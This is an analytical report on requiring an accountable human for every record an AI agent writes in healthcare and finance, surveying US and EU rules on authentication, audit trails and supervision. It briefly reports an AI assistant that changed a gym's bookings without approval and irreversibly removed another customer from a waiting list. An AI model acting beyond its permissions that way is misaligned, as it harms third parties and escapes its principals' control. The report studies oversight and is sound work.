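# Requiring an accountable human for every record an AI agent writes in medicine and finance

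## What would the rule demand, and of which records?

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. They can operate other software to search databases, fill in forms and post transactions. Hospitals and finance departments have begun to use them on medical charts and company ledgers, which other people may have to trust years later. Record-keeping in both fields developed around human authors. A nurse who finds a strange dose in a chart, or an auditor who finds a strange figure in a ledger, can find out who entered it and ask them. When an agent makes the entry, possibly on a task it received from another agent, there is no such person to ask unless somebody has arranged for one. In May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA and five partner agencies listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of agentic AI (CISA,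 2026).

One way to close the gap is to treat an AI-initiated write to a regulated record as valid only if its delegation chain leads back to a named, reachable person. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly holds that every action by any AI agent must trace back to "a real human" who is accountable for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, goes further, calling for every consequential action to be traceable to a human, within what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

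Other versions do not require a person. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that organisations tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, want a trail to "a human or institutional source". A hospital's pharmacy department would satisfy both recommendations but not the rule, which requires a named person who can be contacted. That extra requirement needs its own defence.

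### What counts as a write to a regulated record

A record is regulated if a law or a regulator governs its content, authorship, alteration and retention. Examples include medical charts, the batch records a drug manufacturer keeps for each lot, a broker's books, and a company's general ledger (the master account of its transactions). An agent's scratch notes are usually not regulated. Because the test applies to the record, the rule can cover some of what an agent writes and not the rest.

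A write is the creation, change or deletion of an entry. It is AI-initiated if an agent triggers it, whether or not a person approves it first. For example, if an agent drafts a prescription order and a doctor accepts it with one click, the order is an AI-initiated write, though an easy one to trace.

"Valid" refers to an entry's standing, not its accuracy, since an untraceable entry may be correct and a wrong dose remains wrong even when its author is known. Software should refuse a write that lacks a chain to a person, and staff who discover such an entry already in the record should treat it as unconfirmed until someone takes responsibility for it. Bucci and Lu apply the same default to delegated authority in general: a system that cannot verify its authority for an action must not proceed. "Reachable" excludes anyone who has left the organisation or cannot open the record. The accountable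 person must be able to explain and correct the entry, and must bear the consequences if it is wrong.

### Why writing differs from reading and advising

An agent does not change a chart by reading it or giving advice. Reading can still do harm, for instance if the agent leaks the chart, and Surapani and colleagues hold that reads need authorisation as well. Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes the state of its surroundings. A system that does neither may still influence a decision.

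A change to a regulated record has wider effects than a change to most other files. Nurses, doctors and auditors who read the entry later rely on it without having seen how it was made. Other software uses it too. Programs that check for drug interactions read the medication list, and ledger entries feed into the month's accounts. No one can quietly erase the entry, either. People usually correct a chart by adding an amendment, and a ledger by adding a second entry that reverses the first, and both methods leave the original legible.

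In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) would base how strictly to control a delegated task partly on whether it is reversible. They class flagging a database entry as reversible, and executing a trade or deleting a database as irreversible. A chart entry is only partly reversible, because staff can amend the text in minutes but nobody can take back a dose that a nurse has already given based on it.

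An AI agent's change to a record can affect people other than its user, as a small case from outside regulated records shows. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, issued a warning after an AI assistant whose user wanted a class changed a gym's booking system without approval. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer, who had no dealings with it, from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal.

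The boundary between advising and writing is imperfect. As Bucci and Lu point out, software that filters, ranks or prepares options can shape an outcome without formally deciding it. If a doctor copies an agent's suggested dose into the chart by hand, the rule does not apply, because a human wrote the entry. That seems tolerable, since the chart at least names the doctor, but it means the rule governs who enters a record and only indirectly who comes up with its content.

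### Two chains, one clinical and one financial

Dr Rao, a physician at an outpatient clinic, sees a patient just out of hospital, where doctors switched the patient's blood thinner from warfarin to apixaban. She asks her assistant agent to update the patient's medication list. The assistant calls a reconciliation agent, which compares the clinic's list with the hospital's discharge summary to find what changed. The reconciliation agent then calls a third agent, which has permission to write to the chart. That agent adds apixaban and ends warfarin. If it added apixaban but failed to end warfarin, the list would show two blood thinners, and a patient who took both could bleed dangerously.

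Ms Lee, a financial controller, is in charge of a company's books. She starts the month-end close, which settles the month's figures. An orchestrating agent, which divides the work among other agents, calls an accrual agent to record costs that the company has incurred but suppliers have not yet billed. The accrual agent finds a maintenance job with no invoice, estimates the bill from earlier ones, and posts $48,200 as an expense with a matching liability.

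A hop is one handover of authority, and the delegation chain is the ordered series of hops from the person to the write. Dr Rao's chain has three hops and Ms Lee's has two. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Surapani and colleagues also apply the word to agents and tools, but the narrower sense is more useful for records. Even in that sense, Ms Lee may not be the principal, because the ledger belongs to the company and the agents arguably act for it. Because a principal can be a company, the rule also requires a named human who is accountable.

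Authority starts with a person's original grant, the root authorisation, and every later hop derives from it. People often place that person at the "end" of the chain, which is where an investigator working backwards from the entry finds her. In Bucci and Lu's account, no automated system generates authority of its own, so a trail that stops at an agent has not reached the root, however well the agent is identified. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a design for access-control software, models the grant as a contractual relation between a human and an agent, and the agent may then pass on parts of the authority it received.

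Under scope narrowing, each hop may pass on no more authority than it received. IMDA applies the same limit to the person who starts the chain, who should not give an agent permissions that they lack themselves. If Ms Lee may not change suppliers' bank details, no agent under her may do so. Without that limit, a change could be traced correctly to Ms Lee even though she had no power to order it.

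Authority also needs to be separated from information. Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and another of where content came from. The hospital doctor who wrote the discharge summary supplied the facts behind Dr Rao's new list but delegated nothing. If the summary was wrong, that would largely explain the error, but the hospital doctor still would not be the root. Surapani and colleagues also note that delegation can branch and merge, so "chain" is a convenient simplification.

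An agent three hops deep in a long chain can cause harm that nobody can trace to a responsible human, according to *AI Identity* (2026), and Dr Rao's writing agent is that deep. Whether a credential can carry her name that far is a technical question. A request's meaning can also change as agents pass it along. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent in a long chain will act as an "unthinking router", passing on a slightly wrong request because nothing in it looks forbidden.

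Dr Rao and Ms Lee have not yet seen the entries made in their names. If the writing agent had shown Dr Rao the new list and she had agreed to it, that would have been a case-specific approval. Ms Lee gave a standing delegation, which authorises a whole class of writes in advance. Either would satisfy the bare rule, which does not specify how much freedom an agent should have.

### Four roles inside the word "accountable"

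Calling a doctor accountable for a chart entry may mean that she asked for it, approved it, signed it, or will answer for it if it does harm. The differences seldom mattered when one person wrote and signed an entry by hand, but when an agent writes it, these roles can fall to different people.

The person who asks an agent to do something starts the chain, but may know very little about what follows. *The Interposition Problem*, a contributor's post on the EU discussion platform Futurium, describes a user who tells an agent to handle an inbox and finds that it has committed her to a financial arrangement. She authorised the agent but did not make the decision. Similarly, Ms Lee started the close but never considered the figure of $48,200.

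Approving means judging a particular write after seeing its content. A pharmacist might do this in the clinic. In the company, an accounting manager might do it, because segregation of duties stops one party from both preparing and approving the same transaction. Signing often comes later and covers much more. Dr Rao signs a note of the whole visit, and the company's finance chief signs accounts that include the $48,200 only as part of a larger total. The rule requires a person who answers for harm, who may be any of these people or someone else. A request, an approval or a signature is evidence of who that person should be, but it isn't conclusive.

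Much of the practical advice assigns duties over the system rather than responsibility for each entry. Advice in New Business, a British business publication, is to decide beforehand who owns an agentic system, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. Fulmore (2026) comes closer in *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, calling for one named human to own each agent's output. Even this could fall short of the rule, because the accrual agent's owner might be a systems accountant who has never heard of the maintenance job. The rule would be met only if that accountant agreed to answer for each entry the agent posts.

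Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), writing in *Agentic AI in Healthcare* for the trade association of health-record vendors and a committee of physicians, give the example of prior authorisation, the insurer's approval that some treatments need in advance. In their example, an agent submits the request and nobody reviews it, because the agent was built to spare people the review. They ask who is accountable for the denial that arrives a week later.

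### How far agents already do this work

Many of the agents in clinical use prepare entries for a clinician to accept. Oracle Health's Clinical AI Agent listens to the visit and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, referrals, prescriptions and refills, which the physician reviews and approves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. At Advocate Health, a US hospital system, agents built on software from the health-record vendor Epic automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) also describes agents at Advocate and ECU Health that only summarise charts and are therefore readers under the definitions above.

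Some projects go further. In May, *AI Roundup* reported that Utah had begun the first US pilot of autonomous AI prescribing (Shroff, 2026). CVS Health, Cigna and two clinical software firms are using OpenAI agents that navigate health-record systems and insurers' portals for tasks such as referrals and prior authorisations (Landi, 2026, *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*). Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027, though an Epic executive did not specify which functions they would reach (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). A chain could then begin in one company's product and finish in another's chart.

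None of these accounts describes three agents passing a medication list from one to the next, as Dr Rao's do, so her example goes somewhat beyond the public evidence. A November review by Ardic (2026) found that research on clinical agents is still largely technical validation and proofs of concept, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

Ms Lee's case is closer to products on sale. SAP's *Accounting Accruals Agent* calculates accruals from past data and accounting policies, then gives accountants a filled-in list of journal entries to confirm. Microsoft's finance department has built an agent that posts journal entries and connects to its SAP ledger software. Microsoft's *Accounting & Finance Operations* describes a wider platform for journal entries and reconciliations that keeps people in the loop. Fulmore notes that BlackLine, another accounting software firm,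 made its agents for preparing the close generally available in July 2026. He also cites a KPMG survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders, in which active use of AI in finance rose from 30 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in March 2026. That figure covers AI of every kind and does not measure how many companies let an agent post entries.

In well-designed deployments, nothing posts without approval, according to Corporate Finance Institute's *AI Agents for Month-End Close Automation*. This is a standard of good practice, and the source doesn't report how many firms meet it. Ms Lee's accrual agent would fail it because the agent posted the $48,200 by itself.

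## Do the rules for health and drug records already require a responsible person?

The standard that Ms Lee's accrual agent failed is voluntary, but binding laws cover medical charts and drug-manufacturing records. Nearly all of these laws are older than AI agents. The strictest require a human to authenticate an entry, which means confirming it as their own with a signature or an electronic equivalent. Others only require the computer system to give each user a unique identity or to keep a log of changes. An AI agent with its own login can meet these weaker requirements with no person involved, so only human authentication comes close to the proposed rule.

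### Hospital charts

US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal conditions, including one on medical records (42 CFR 482.24). The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires every entry to be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated by "the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service". Hospitals must also have a system for identifying authors, according to inspectors' guidance reproduced by ASPE, a policy office in the US health department.

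The hospital rule is close to the proposed rule because it requires a human, specifically the one who answers for the care, to authenticate the entry. The text doesn't mention software, but it is hard to read "person responsible" as including an agent, so an agent's login could not authenticate the agent's own entry. The rule doesn't restrict who types the entry, so a clerk or an agent can do it if the responsible clinician then authenticates it.

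The rule is stricter for orders, such as those for drugs and tests. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, gives the full wording in *Order Authentication Requirements*. The practitioner who gave the order must authenticate it promptly. Another practitioner may do so only if they are responsible for the patient's care and are acting within state law and the hospital's policies. A colleague covering for Dr Rao might qualify, but the systems manager who looks after her agents would not, even if the hospital had named that manager as the agents' owner.

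The rule is looser about timing. It requires orders to be authenticated "promptly" but sets no deadline for other entries. Authentication must also be consistent with hospital policy, which seems to let each hospital decide whether one signature at the end of a visit covers the whole note. Nurses could then rely on an agent's entry for hours before anyone signs it.

Hospitals already let staff act first and get the signature later. Under a standing order, a nurse can begin a set treatment when a patient meets criteria that a doctor approved in advance. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in a letter that the responsible practitioner must authenticate the use of a standing order, but that the paperwork should not delay an emergency response. This is an imperfect precedent for standing delegation to an AI agent, because a trained nurse normally judges whether the patient fits the order,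 whereas the agent would make that judgement itself.

Another Medicare record rule may be a better fit. It requires the corresponding professional to countersign every entry by assistant-level staff, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If regulators wanted to fit agents into this existing hierarchy, they could treat them as assistants whose entries always need a countersignature.

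### HIPAA, where a program can be the user

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies much more widely than the hospital rule because it also covers doctors' practices and insurers. The eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires their computer systems to have a unique name or number for each user and a mechanism to record and examine activity. Organisations must also verify that any "person or entity" seeking access is the one it claims to be, but none of these safeguards requires anyone to sign a record.

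The same text limits access to "persons or software programs" that hold access rights, so a program can have its own right to work in patient records. If the clinic gives Dr Rao's writing agent its own login, the log will show which program ended the warfarin and when. These safeguards don't require the log to show that the program was working for Dr Rao.

If the agent used Dr Rao's login, the log would show her as the author of entries she had never seen, and nobody could separate her work from the agent's. That seems to defeat the purpose of a unique identifier, so HIPAA pushes clinics towards giving each agent its own identity. The log is then more accurate, but the entry no longer includes the doctor's name unless the clinic records it separately.

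### Controlled drugs: anyone may prepare, only the prescriber may sign

The clearest model for AI agents is a 2010 rule on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids, which the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces. Under the eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, the practitioner or the practitioner's "agent" may enter the data. In a rule from 2010, "agent" presumably means a human assistant, such as a nurse. The software then displays the patient's name, the drug, its strength and quantity, the directions, any refills, and the practitioner's name and DEA number. The practitioner marks each prescription as ready to sign. If anyone changes those details afterwards, the software must require another review.

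Signing is a separate, deliberate step. While the screen shows the prescription's details and a notice that the next step is a legal signature, the practitioner must supply two of three proofs of identity: something they know, such as a password, a biometric, such as a fingerprint, and a separate physical device. The software then records the time, digitally signs the prescription and archives it. It must not send an unsigned prescription, and any later change to the required information cancels the prescription.

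Several provisions protect the link between the signature and the person. Practitioners may not lend out the device or share the password, and they can lose their DEA registration if they are careless with either. The software must refuse a signature from anyone except the prescriber named on the prescription. When a practitioner leaves, the practice must withdraw their permission to sign on the day it discovers the change, which covers part of what the proposed rule means by "reachable". Each month the software gives practitioners a list of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name. If they find a prescription they did not sign, they must report it within one business day.

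Under the rule, if an agent enters the information and the practitioner signs, the practitioner is responsible for any failure to meet the law's requirements. A prescription from software that lacks the required functions is not valid, even if the dose is appropriate. "Valid" means the same here as in the proposed rule.

An AI agent could arguably fill in such a prescription today, provided that it could not complete the signature. The rule's audit trail covers the creation and alteration of a prescription, but the log has to identify the "person" who acted only "where applicable", so three handoffs between software agents might go unrecorded. The accountable person would still be clear, because the DEA puts a human at the last step, without reconstructing the delegation chain behind it.

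Signing this way takes clinicians' time. A practitioner can use one two-factor login to sign several prescriptions for the same patient, but only after marking each as ready. A busy clinic could hardly do this for every chart change. The procedure also proves only that the details were on the screen when the practitioner signed, and a hurried doctor may not have read them.

### Drug-manufacturing records

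Drug inspectors expect records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). "Attributable" means a reader can tell who made an entry. This is a weaker requirement than authentication, because an entry can be attributable to someone who never confirmed it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this principle to computers partly through 21 CFR Part 11, which it issued in 1997. Part 11 covers electronic records that other FDA regulations, which FDA calls predicate rules, require a company to keep. Under the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, a company must keep an audit trail with the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records, and no change may hide what was recorded before. Read alone, that clause does not expressly require the operator's name or settle whether an AI agent counts as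 an operator.

Other clauses refer to people. One requires the system to check that only "authorized individuals" can use it, sign a record or alter one. An agent that alters a batch record under its own login fits that wording badly. A manufacturer could argue that an authorised individual was using the system through the agent, but it would then have to know which individual. The delegation chain is meant to identify that person.

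Part 11 controls signatures more tightly. Each must be unique to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it, under the eCFR's *General requirements*. A signature that does not rely on biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, and only its genuine owner may use it, according to the eCFR. A company must also link the signature to its record so that nobody can readily copy it onto another, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). An agent therefore cannot sign on someone's behalf. Part 11 also requires written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions "initiated under their electronic signatures". If a supervisor's signature sets an agent to work, the supervisor could arguably be responsible for what the agent does next.

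The predicate rules, not Part 11, determine which entries need a signature. An agent's entry in a record that needs no signature may require only access controls and a log.

FDA has also said that it will not enforce all of Part 11. Companies had complained that some readings of it raised costs and discouraged new technology. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), FDA announced "enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not intend to act against companies over certain requirements, though they remain law. The discretion covers Part 11's own requirements for validation (showing that a system works as intended), audit trails, record retention and copying. It also covers every Part 11 requirement for systems running before 20 August 1997, if they meet certain conditions.

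FDA relaxed the audit trail requirement but kept the access limits, authority checks, accountability policies and signature requirements in force. The predicate rules also stayed in force, and some of them separately require dates or forbid changes that obscure earlier entries. The relaxation matters little for a signed record, but for an unsigned entry by an agent, the audit trail may be the only evidence that an agent was involved. FDA's non-binding advice is that audit trails are particularly appropriate where users create, modify or delete regulated records in normal operation, as an agent would.

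FDA intended the 2003 policy to apply only while it rewrote Part 11. Clinical Leader (2025) reported in August that the agency had still not issued a revision. FDA has instead added guidance for particular settings. For clinical trials, it published a draft in 2017 and a final version in 2024 (Cooley, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems*, 2024).

### FDA's first warning about an AI agent

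FDA applied a predicate rule to AI agents in April 2026, in a warning letter to a small manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The owner had told inspectors that she used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how a company makes a drug. The company had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner said she hadn't known it was required because the agent never told her.

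FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) treated the failure to review AI-generated documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). That regulation makes a company's quality unit, the staff who approve or reject its products and procedures, responsible for approving specifications. If the company resumes production and uses AI, "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear any AI agent output used to help meet manufacturing rules.

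According to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the letter was the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. The law firm stresses that FDA does not prohibit AI in drug manufacturing, and advises companies to document who reviewed each AI output and how.

The letter is strong evidence of FDA's attitude but weaker evidence of what the law requires for individual entries. Purolea was an extreme case, since inspectors found insects and filth in the building and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The regulation that FDA cited concerns procedures and specifications, which a company writes once and uses many times. FDA's phrase "any output" is broader, and DLA Piper reads it as covering all AI-generated outputs. It is still unclear whether FDA would require a person to clear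 every temperature reading that an agent copies into a batch record.

### Europe's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing

In July 2025 European regulators published drafts of two annexes to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Annex 22 is new and deals specifically with AI. Annex 11, on computerised systems, dates from 2011, and the draft expands it from five pages to 19. The longer version strengthens the controls on audit trails, electronic signatures and data integrity, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

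The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international body of drug inspectorates, covers "critical" uses of AI, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for critical purposes. An agent that writes to a batch record seems to affect data integrity directly. The draft would therefore probably exclude it even if a named person approved every entry, and in that respect is stricter than the proposed rule.

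The consultant Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft does not mention agents by name. In his reading, an agent built on a language model is a form of generative AI, so the draft's rules for generative AI apply to it.

Where the draft does allow AI, it gives people defined duties. For non-critical uses of generative AI, trained and qualified staff must always be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose, which the draft calls having a human in the loop. In critical uses, a human operator may make a decision using input from a permitted model, and the manufacturer may therefore have tested the model less thoroughly. In that case, the manufacturer should include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's use, monitor the operator's performance and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk,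 the operator may have to check every output.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade-off in which the company may test the model less but must watch the reviewer more closely. One of his clients used AI to classify the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and underrated deviations at a packaging site. Quality staff approved each classification because each looked plausible, and the company found the error only when it compared several months of results. Every record already had a human approver, so requiring a responsible person would not have caught the problem.

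Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). A major objection was that the guidelines should not ban a technology outright. Paris (2026), reporting in *European GMP Regulations* on a talk by an EMA official, wrote that many respondents wanted the limits to depend on the risk, the intended use and the controls in place. Annex 11 drew about 2,900 comments.

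Drapeau raises a practical problem with allowing language models. The draft requires companies to keep test cases separate from training data, but a manufacturer cannot prove this for a model it did not train. The vendor may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing. If technical evidence is this hard to get, more of the assurance has to come from the people who use the model. Drapeau concludes that a qualified human will have to answer for the final decision whether or not the ban stays. That seems right about accountability, but the ban still matters a great deal to companies because it determines whether an agent may handle a critical record at all.

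EMA is reconsidering the ban. On 30 June and 1 July 2026, it held a workshop on "guardrails", safeguards meant to prevent or catch a model's errors. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions including what human oversight would still be necessary with guardrails in place, and whether some critical decisions should stay closed to generative AI regardless of safeguards. EMA had expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording could change, so the ban remains a proposal. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until it is replaced.

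### What Dr Rao would have to sign

The drug-manufacturing rules do not apply to Dr Rao because she treats patients and does not make drugs. What she must sign depends largely on who runs her clinic.

If it belongs to a hospital, the hospital chart rule applies, because that rule also covers outpatients' records. The writing agent may add apixaban and end warfarin, but Dr Rao, as the person responsible for the service, must authenticate both changes. If the agent also sends a prescription to a pharmacy or cancels one, that is an order, which she must authenticate promptly. Hospital policy might let her signature on the visit note cover all of this, in which case she could satisfy the rule on Friday afternoon without opening the medication list.

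If Dr Rao and her partners own the clinic, HIPAA applies but the hospital rule does not. A log that names only the AI agent that wrote the record could satisfy HIPAA's technical safeguards, though state law or an insurer's billing rules may still require her signature.

Neither blood thinner is a controlled drug. If the discharge summary had listed an opioid and Dr Rao wanted to prescribe more of it, the agent could have prepared the prescription but gone no further without her.

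The table sorts AI-initiated writes by what US law already demands.

| AI-initiated write | Main rule | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital chart entry | 42 CFR 482.24(c)(1) | Authentication by the person responsible for the service |
| Hospital order | 42 CFR 482.24(c)(2) | Prompt authentication by the ordering practitioner or an eligible colleague |
| Controlled-drug prescription | 21 CFR Part 1311 | The prescriber's two-factor signature before sending |
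| Drug specification or procedure | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Approval by the quality unit, through a human if an AI agent wrote it |
| Other electronic drug-manufacturing record | 21 CFR Part 11 | Access limits and a log, plus a signature if a predicate rule calls for one |
| Chart entry outside a hospital | 45 CFR 164.312 | Attribution to a unique user, which may be a program |

The proposed rule would add fairly little for writes that need a human's signature or approval, since the law already makes someone answerable for the entry. It would mainly add a record of the steps linking that person to the write. FHIR, a common format for exchanging health data, has a place to store this history, but none of these rules requires a clinic to fill it in. The proposed rule would change much more for writes that need only attribution, where a program's name can now be enough.

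## Do the rules for financial records already require a responsible person?

US financial law makes officers and supervisors responsible for the systems that produce a company's records, but rarely requires anyone to sign an individual ledger entry. A hospital doctor must authenticate the entries for the care she provides, but the $48,200 entry in Ms Lee's ledger can be lawful even though nobody approved it, if the company's controls over such entries are good enough. Stockbrokers face stricter rules, some of which come close to requiring a named person.

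### Officers answer for the accounts as a whole

The basic duty comes from section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which applies mainly to public companies. Most of the rules below would not apply to a private company, so this section assumes that Ms Lee's is public. Her company must keep books that reflect its transactions accurately, fairly and "in reasonable detail". It must also maintain internal accounting controls, the checks that prevent or catch errors and fraud. These must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation, that the ledger can support proper financial statements, and that staff regularly compare recorded assets with the real ones.

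Management's authorisation may be "general", which resembles standing delegation, or "specific", which resembles case-specific approval. Ms Lee's instruction to run the close could therefore count as authority for the accrual, if company policy lets her give it. "Reasonable" means what would satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. The section doesn't require a signature or say who must make an entry.

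Individuals break the section if they knowingly falsify the books or bypass the controls. An accountant who switched off the accrual agent's spending limit to push an entry through might break it. If the agent makes a bad estimate, nobody has knowingly done either, and the duty to keep accurate books falls on the company. The proposed rule would differ most here, because it would make a person accountable for unintentional errors as well as fraud.

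Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report ("Corporate responsibility for financial reports", U.S. Code, 2019). They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement and presents the company's finances fairly. They must also accept responsibility for the internal controls and confirm that they have evaluated them.

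Section 404, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Management assessment of internal controls*, also requires the annual report to state that management is responsible for the controls over financial reporting and to assess whether they worked at year-end. At larger public companies, an outside auditor must give an opinion on the controls too.

The finance chief at Ms Lee's company is thus a named person who can face consequences if the accounts are wrong. But the proposed rule would also require her to explain the $48,200, and she probably could not. The figure may be too small to be material, that is, to influence an investor.

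### Brokers' records can name a person, or a code

Brokerage firms must also preserve records under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They must keep ledgers for six years and memoranda of customers' orders for three, according to CertFuel's *Broker-Dealer Books and Records*, an exam guide. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms can either store electronic records in a form that nobody can alter or allow changes and keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail.

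The SEC says the audit trail must show every modification and deletion and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), it must also include the date and time of automated actions, and a unique identifier can replace the individual's name. An agent's change to a broker's ledger would therefore appear in the trail, but "if applicable" seems to allow for changes for which no individual is responsible. The DEA's rule on prescription logs has a similar gap.

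The requirements for order memoranda come closer to the proposed rule. Under SEC Rule 17a-3, a memorandum must identify the person responsible for the account and, in general, the person who entered the order. If the firm's system has no room to identify the person who entered the order, the rule lets the firm leave that out, but the firm must keep the information in a separate record and produce it when a regulator asks. FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight, also accepts a code on the order ticket in place of a name, on the same condition. A firm could do the same for agents by putting a short identifier on each entry and keeping a separate list of the people they identify.

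### Supervisors answer for people, and agents are not people

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every firm to supervise the people who work for it. The firm has final responsibility, but it must also assign each registered person to a named supervisor. A registered principal, a manager who has qualified with FINRA, must review the firm's securities transactions and leave written evidence of the review. A supplementary note to the rule allows a risk-based approach, so the principal does not have to examine every transaction in detail. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities or report to the people they supervise, unless the firm's size or the supervisor's position makes compliance impossible. The firm must record supervisors' names and the dates they served, so an investigator can find out years later who was in charge.

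FINRA's qualification rules also cover bookkeeping. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* makes a financial and operations principal responsible for the individuals who maintain the books used to prepare the firm's regulatory reports. Managers who approve general ledger work or "posting entries to a member's books and records" must register as well. If Ms Lee worked for a broker, she would almost certainly need to register.

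These rules are written for work done by people. The supervision rule covers "associated persons", a term that presumably excludes software, and the bookkeeping duty covers "individuals". When an agent takes over a clerk's postings, the clerk's supervisor no longer has a person to supervise for that work. The firm must still have a reasonable supervisory system, but these provisions don't specify which human must supervise the agent.

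### A registered human behind each trading algorithm

FINRA has already dealt with this problem in trading. When it proposed a new rule, it pointed out that by 2015 automated systems were sending orders that a human trader would have needed to be registered to send. It was concerned that some of the designers of these systems did not know enough about market rules.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) announced a registration rule that took effect in January 2017. Anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares or certain related securities must pass an exam and register as a securities trader. The rule also covers anyone who supervises that work day to day. FINRA wanted each firm to identify at least one person who understood both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm would comply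 with the rules.

Under the notice, a head trader who designs a strategy and a lead developer who runs the team that codes it must both register, but a junior developer on the team presumably need not. Changing the benchmark that a strategy uses is normally a significant modification, but changing the data supplier normally isn't. If a firm buys a finished algorithm and doesn't modify it, the employee who monitors its performance must be registered. The firm remains responsible for what the algorithm does, regardless of who built it.

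FINRA also excluded software that only suggests trades, but its rule covers the same software once it can generate orders. The proposed rule for records similarly separates giving advice from writing records.

This precedent supports naming a human for an automated system, including one from an outside vendor. Naming someone has some force because FINRA can discipline registered people. The precedent doesn't go as far as the proposed rule, since the registered person answers for the algorithm's design or supervision and need not account for each order. Applied to Ms Lee's company, it would give the accrual agent a qualified owner, which is roughly what Fulmore recommends.

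The analogy is also weaker for language models. A trading firm can usually tell when someone has changed its code, but an accrual agent's behaviour may change because a vendor has updated the model. Nobody at the company would then have made the "significant modification". In that case, FINRA's requirement for a registered monitor would matter more than its requirement for a registered designer.

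### FINRA's 2026 report offers considerations

FINRA has not extended the algorithm rule to AI agents in general. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists the risks of these agents, including acting without human approval, exceeding the authority the user intended to give, and carrying out multi-step tasks that are hard to trace afterwards. The last two resemble the problems that scope narrowing and delegation chains are meant to solve.

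The report then suggests that firms might consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to limit its behaviour. FINRA introduces these with "Considerations may include", and none is a new requirement. FINRA doesn't say that each agent needs a named supervisor, but it does say that its existing rules are meant to be technologically neutral and continue to apply, so a firm can't use an agent to escape its duty to supervise.

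Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, reports on FINRA's conversations with firms that were starting to put agents to practical use. He lists agents that run business processes across several systems and agents that execute trades, among others. The post carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or interpretations, but an agent that generates orders for shares seems to fit the existing definition of a trading algorithm, so the people responsible for it may already have to register. An agent that only posts the resulting entries would not fit that definition.

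### COSO ties human involvement to risk

Ms Lee's company is not a broker, so FINRA's rules do not apply to it. Its accountants are more likely to follow COSO, a private body that five US accounting and auditing associations sponsor. Companies use COSO's 2013 framework more than any other to evaluate their controls over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*.

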